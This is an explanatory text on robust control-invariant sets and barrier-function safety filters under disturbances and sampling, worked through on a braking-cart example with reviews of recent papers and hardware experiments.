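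For a polyhedron, the engineer tightens each face by the largest disturbance in that face's direction, as in the vertex control theorem's version for disturbances. If w̄ lists these amounts, the condition at a corner p with input u is F(Ap + Bu) + w̄ ≤ y. These inequalities are still linear, and they are exact for linear dynamics.

On the cart's face x + av ≤ 1, full braking now changes x + av at rate v − 0.8a in the worst case. So a must rise from √2 to √2.5, which reduces the parallelogram's area by 11%, to 2.53. If the faces can shift but not rotate, the largest robust parallelogram is |x| ≤ 0.8, |x + √2v| ≤ 0.8, which reduces the original area by 36%.

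**Ellipsoids.** The function sᵀPs must not grow on the boundary for any w with |w| ≤ w̄. It is enough to find a positive multiplier μ such that

(rate of sᵀPs) + μ(sᵀPs − w²/w̄²) ≤ 0 for all s and w.

On the boundary sᵀPs = 1, so the bracket is non-negative for every allowed w and the rate cannot be positive. In the variables Q and Y, the matrix inequality gains two terms:

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + μQ + (w̄²/μ)DDᵀ ⪯ 0,

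where D is the direction in which w acts. Because μ multiplies Q, the engineer tries several values of μ and solves a convex program for each.

For the cart, D = B. With μ = 0.15, one solution is Q = [[1, −0.394], [−0.394, 1.384]] and u = −0.865x − 0.738v. This gives the earlier best ellipse with its velocities scaled by √0.8. Its area is 3.48, again 11% smaller than before scaling.

A barrier function's decay condition needs a margin for the worst effect of the disturbance w on the rate of change of h. With the old function h = 1 − x − v²/2, the condition becomes u ≤ −1.2 + ch/v. At h = 0 this requires more braking than the cart has, so the engineer has to change h as well as add the margin. With h = 1 − x − v²/1.6, the condition is u ≤ −1 + 0.8ch/v, and full braking always satisfies it.

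| Region for the cart | Area without push | Area with push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True safe region | 5.33 | 4.77 | 11% |
| Parallelogram, faces free to turn | 2.83 | 2.53 | 11% |
| Parallelogram, fixed face directions | 2.83 | 1.81 | 36% |
| Six faces, fixed directions | 3.00 | 2.56 | 15% |
| Best ellipse | 3.89 | 3.48 | 11% |

The losses are equal in this example because the push acts exactly where the brakes act and the walls limit only the position. Measuring speed in units of √0.8 and time in units of 1/√0.8 then makes the disturbed cart's worst case identical to the original cart, so any region that is free to change shape shrinks by the same factor. Adding a speed limit of |v| ≤ 1 breaks this equivalence, and the true region then loses only 2% while the six-faced polygon still loses 15%.

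### When the region is too small

Disturbances also set a minimum size for the safe region. Houska and colleagues describe the smallest robustly invariant set for a fixed, stabilising linear controller as the infinite sum W + AW + A²W + …, where W is the set of disturbances and A includes the controller. Each term is the remaining effect of a push from one, two or more steps ago. Under u = −x − v, pushes of up to 0.2 can drive the cart almost 0.28 from the middle of the track, so any robust region for this controller must extend at least that far from the middle.

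Disturbance affects which base set a backup policy can use. The cart's base set was the states at rest between the walls, but an unknown push sets a resting cart in motion. The base set therefore has to be a region with some width in both position and velocity, such as a robust ellipse.

The effect of pushes also accumulates over the backup policy's simulation. Pushes can shift the cart by 0.001 in one time step of 0.1, but by 0.4 over 2 units of time. SPICE's margins grew with its horizon for the same reason.

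### A margin that allows a small excursion

An engineer who can't keep h non-negative under every disturbance can at least limit how far it falls. Suppose a disturbance of size at most δ adds to the input, and a = gᵀ∇h measures the input's influence on h. The filter requires

(rate of h in the model) ≥ −ch + |a|²/ε.

The disturbance lowers the actual rate of change of h by at most |a|δ, which is never more than |a|²/ε + εδ²/4. So if h starts non-negative and the filter always has a solution, h never falls below −εδ²/(4c). This property is called input-to-state safety. A smaller ε makes the filter stricter and reduces how far h can fall below zero.

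*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) lets ε vary with h, so the filter can be strict near the boundary and lenient far inside. In its detailed simulation of an automated truck following another vehicle, a controller designed assuming no disturbance avoided a crash, but h became negative. Because h ≥ 0 required a safe following distance, leaving the certified region did not immediately mean a collision.

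### What it costs to hold an input

A digital controller applies each input for a fixed interval τ. According to the formula behind the cart's safe action set, holding u for that interval moves the stopping point closer to the wall by (1 + u)τ(v + uτ/2). At v = 1 and τ = 0.1, the stopping point moves 0.1 closer when coasting and 0.21 closer at full acceleration, or 0.126 and 0.265 with the worst push. Full braking (u = −1) doesn't move it, so a filter that checks the whole interval can still use the whole region.

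A filter that checks the continuous-time barrier condition only when it picks an input can let the cart leave the safe region. Suppose v = 0.5, h = 0.1 and c = 10, and there is no push. The condition u ≤ −1 + ch/v then allows full acceleration. Holding that input for 0.1 units of time lowers h by 0.11, to −0.01.

Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, prevent this with two requirements. The product cτ must not exceed 1, and the rate of h must exceed −ch by a margin of τη/2, where η limits how quickly that rate can fall during the interval. Integrating twice gives

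h after time t ≥ (1 − ct)h + (η/2)t(τ − t),

which is non-negative for the whole interval. For the cart η is 2, so the margin is 0.1 and the filter allows only u ≤ 0.8. Holding that input uses up 0.097, and the cart stays inside.

With the margin, the cart's program has no solution near the boundary, where h is below 0.01, although full braking would be safe. Full braking keeps h constant there, but the filter now requires h to rise. The proof by Chaubey and colleagues covers every interval that begins with a solvable program, but it doesn't show that the next program will be solvable. In their simulations, with a new input every 0.05 seconds, every program was solvable. They found η by numerical search, so its value is not certified.

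Their main experiment concerns a different source of error. Sum-of-squares programs need polynomial dynamics, but vehicle models contain sines and cosines. An engineer can approximate these with polynomials and treat the error as a disturbance, or can represent them exactly by treating the sine and cosine as extra state variables whose squares add up to 1. For a turning vehicle, the exact version covered 55.9% of the sampled states, and an approximation in 16 pieces covered 51.1%. The vehicle reached its goal in all 500 runs with the exact version, but in only 92 with the approximation.

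The median closest distance to the obstacle was about 1 millimetre with the exact version and 31 centimetres with the approximation. These distances come from a simulated vehicle that matched the model perfectly. A real vehicle using the exact version would need a further margin.

Another option is to limit the interval itself. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) derives such a limit for robots that, like the cart, choose their acceleration. For a higher-order barrier with decay gains λ₁ and λ₂, it is

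τ ≤ (√(λ₂² + 2λ₁(λ₁ + λ₂)) − λ₂) / (λ₁(λ₁ + λ₂)).

The controller can hold an input for 0.62 units of time if both gains are 1, but for only 0.062 if both are 10. The proof assumes that the obstacle's velocity stays constant during the interval.

Discrete-time barrier functions still need such a check. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) points out that these functions enforce safety only at the sampling instants, so a brief violation can occur in between.

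### Regions built from data

If nobody knows the matrices A and B, recorded motion can take their place. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2025), in *Integration of Prior Knowledge into Direct Learning for Safe Control*, do this for linear systems with a known disturbance bound. They run the machine for T steps and store the states in a matrix X₀, the inputs in U₀ and the next states in X₁. These satisfy X₁ = AX₀ + BU₀ + W₀, where W₀ contains the unknown disturbances. They then look for a matrix G with X₀G = I and use the controller K = U₀G. Multiplying the data equation by G gives

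A + BK = (X₁ − W₀)G.

The left-hand side is the matrix that determines how the state evolves under the controller. The only unknown on the right-hand side is W₀, so a design that works for every possible W₀ ensures safety without requiring a model.

Prior knowledge shrinks the set of possible W₀. If the engineer knows that an entry of A lies between 0.6 and 1, they can rule out any W₀ that implies a value outside that range. The method expresses this with equality constraints, which turn the set of possible matrices into a constrained zonotope. The safe region can be either a constrained zonotope or a polytope. For a polytope, the design searches for G together with a non-negative matrix like the one in Bitsoris's condition.

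In a simulated system with two states, prior knowledge raised the largest tolerable disturbance from 0.05 to 0.08. With a disturbance of 0.04, the design could guarantee that each step moved the state into a copy of the region scaled by 0.76, compared with 0.89 without prior knowledge.

The published proof for polytopes assumes that a face Hs ≤ h limits the size of the state to |h|/‖H‖, which is not true in general. For the sloping face of the cart's parallelogram, this formula gives 0.41, but the region has a corner at v = 1.41. The margin for noise in the data can therefore be too small. Using the distance from the origin to the farthest corner would repair the proof, but the largest tolerable disturbance might then be smaller than reported.

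*Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. The engineer must know which nonlinear terms occur, such as x³ or sin x, but not their coefficients. The engineer also supplies the polytope and a bound on the disturbance.

A corner check still works for nonlinear dynamics if the next state's component along each face's normal is a convex function of the current state, because its maximum is then at a corner. Where the function is not convex, the method adds a quadratic term that makes it convex and includes that term's value in the corner check. In the earlier example, where x becomes 2 − 2x² and both ends of the interval move to 0, adding 2x² cancels the curvature and raises the value at each end from 0 to 2, which is the true maximum.

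This disadvantage is large if one quadratic must cover the whole region, so the method can also divide the region into cells and measure each quadratic from its cell's centre. The next table shows the largest cube |xᵢ| ≤ r the method certified for a simulated system with three states. The baseline bounds the nonlinear terms with a single Lipschitz constant.

| Method | Largest r, no disturbance | Disturbance up to 0.005 | Disturbance up to 0.01 |
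|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 0.605 | – | – |
| One quadratic per face | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 8 cells | 2.29 | 1.78 | 1.37 |
| 64 cells | 2.51 | – | – |

Without disturbances, 64 cells give a cube about 70 times the volume of the baseline's. But a disturbance of only 0.005 removes more than half the volume of the eight-cell cube. In this method, disturbances affect both the recorded data and the future motion, and the design assumes the worst case for both. With a bound of 0.03, none of the robust versions found a solution at the sizes tested.

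The second test simulated a robot arm with a soft joint and four states, without disturbances. The method certified a polytope 5.3 times as large in every direction as the baseline's. However, the polytope's 68 face directions were calculated using the arm's true matrices. The test therefore shows that the method can certify a well-chosen shape from data, but not that it can find one from data alone.

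### Certain within a bound, or likely without one

The guarantees in these two papers are deterministic. They cover every sequence of disturbances within the bound, but no disturbance that exceeds it. A probabilistic guarantee, like that of the risk-aware ellipsoids, instead allows a small chance of failure at each step. If failures at different steps are independent, staying inside the safe region for 1,000 steps with 99% probability requires a failure probability of at most about 1 in 100,000 per step.

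*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a statistical test to check whether a margin is large enough while the robot is running. The test keeps a running score of the evidence, called an e-value. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the disturbance exceeds a margin in fewer than 10% of steps. The score starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/0.9 after every step within the margin, and drops to 0 after a step beyond it. It passes 20 after 29 steps in a row within the margin. If the chance of exceeding the margin were at least 10% at every step, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the engineer can check it at any time without weakening the test.

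The paper applies similar tests to a simulated robot among cones and walls, using a barrier that includes the robot's braking distance. The controller doesn't know the disturbance's distribution, which changes over time. But the method also relies on bounds, since it assumes a known maximum size for the disturbance and a limit on how fast its distribution changes.

### Certified regions on real machines

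The closest real counterpart to the braking cart is the automated truck in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022). The experimenters found a clear difference between the acceleration that a barrier controller commanded and the acceleration the truck delivered. They used the recorded difference to model the disturbance, then showed the advantages of an input-to-state safe design in further experiments. The unproved assumption is that the difference will stay within the modelled range, which test runs can't establish for a heavier load or a wet road.

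*Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) changed the payload on a real robot. With a barrier filter based only on the nominal model, the values of h varied with the payload. Adding an observer, which estimates the disturbance from the robot's motion, made them consistent across payloads. Adding a bound on the observer's error raised h and kept it positive. The guarantee depends on that bound, which the experiments support but cannot prove for every payload and motion.

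*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) tests a planner that bounds all the states a neural model of the robot could reach. In simulation, the planner succeeded more often than ordinary planning under large disturbances and about equally often under small ones. It ran on hardware at about 10 Hz, which is fast enough to use. However, the paper describes its hardware evaluation as qualitative, so it remains unclear whether the real robot always stays within the computed bounds.

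In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested a learned region on a six-joint robot arm. For each posture and direction of motion, a neural network estimates the highest joint speed from which the arm can still stop safely. This estimate is a learned version of the cart's braking distance. A predictive controller then requires a state in its plan to lie in the region.

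Researchers checked 100,000 states near the boundary of each of two safe regions, one for a system with four moving joints and one for a system with five. For 0.91% and 0.72% of these states, respectively, the solver found no way to satisfy the condition for control invariance. The researchers also tried weaker conditions, which let the state leave the region for a limited number of steps as long as it respects the constraints. The weakest condition reduced the failures to 0.02% and 0.07%. The solver may have missed valid solutions in some of these cases, but checking a sample of states cannot prove that any of these conditions holds for the whole region.

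Such a region is still attractive because it can allow a lower cost with few failures, as simulations with an exact model show. A controller that had to end every plan at rest never failed in 400 runs, but its cost was more than 30% above the optimum. When its safety margin was above 30%, the best controller with the learned region failed in under 2% of runs, and its cost was 15 to 18% above the optimum.

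On the real arm, a person moved a target to draw the arm towards obstacles, and the arm violated no constraints. However, the joints had so much friction that the experimenters did not feed the measured state back to the planner. The planner used its own predictions instead, and the arm's built-in controller followed the resulting plan. The test therefore did not show whether the planner could correct for model error. Also, 8% of the control cycles took longer than the 10 milliseconds available. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the learned region are still hard to verify in practice.
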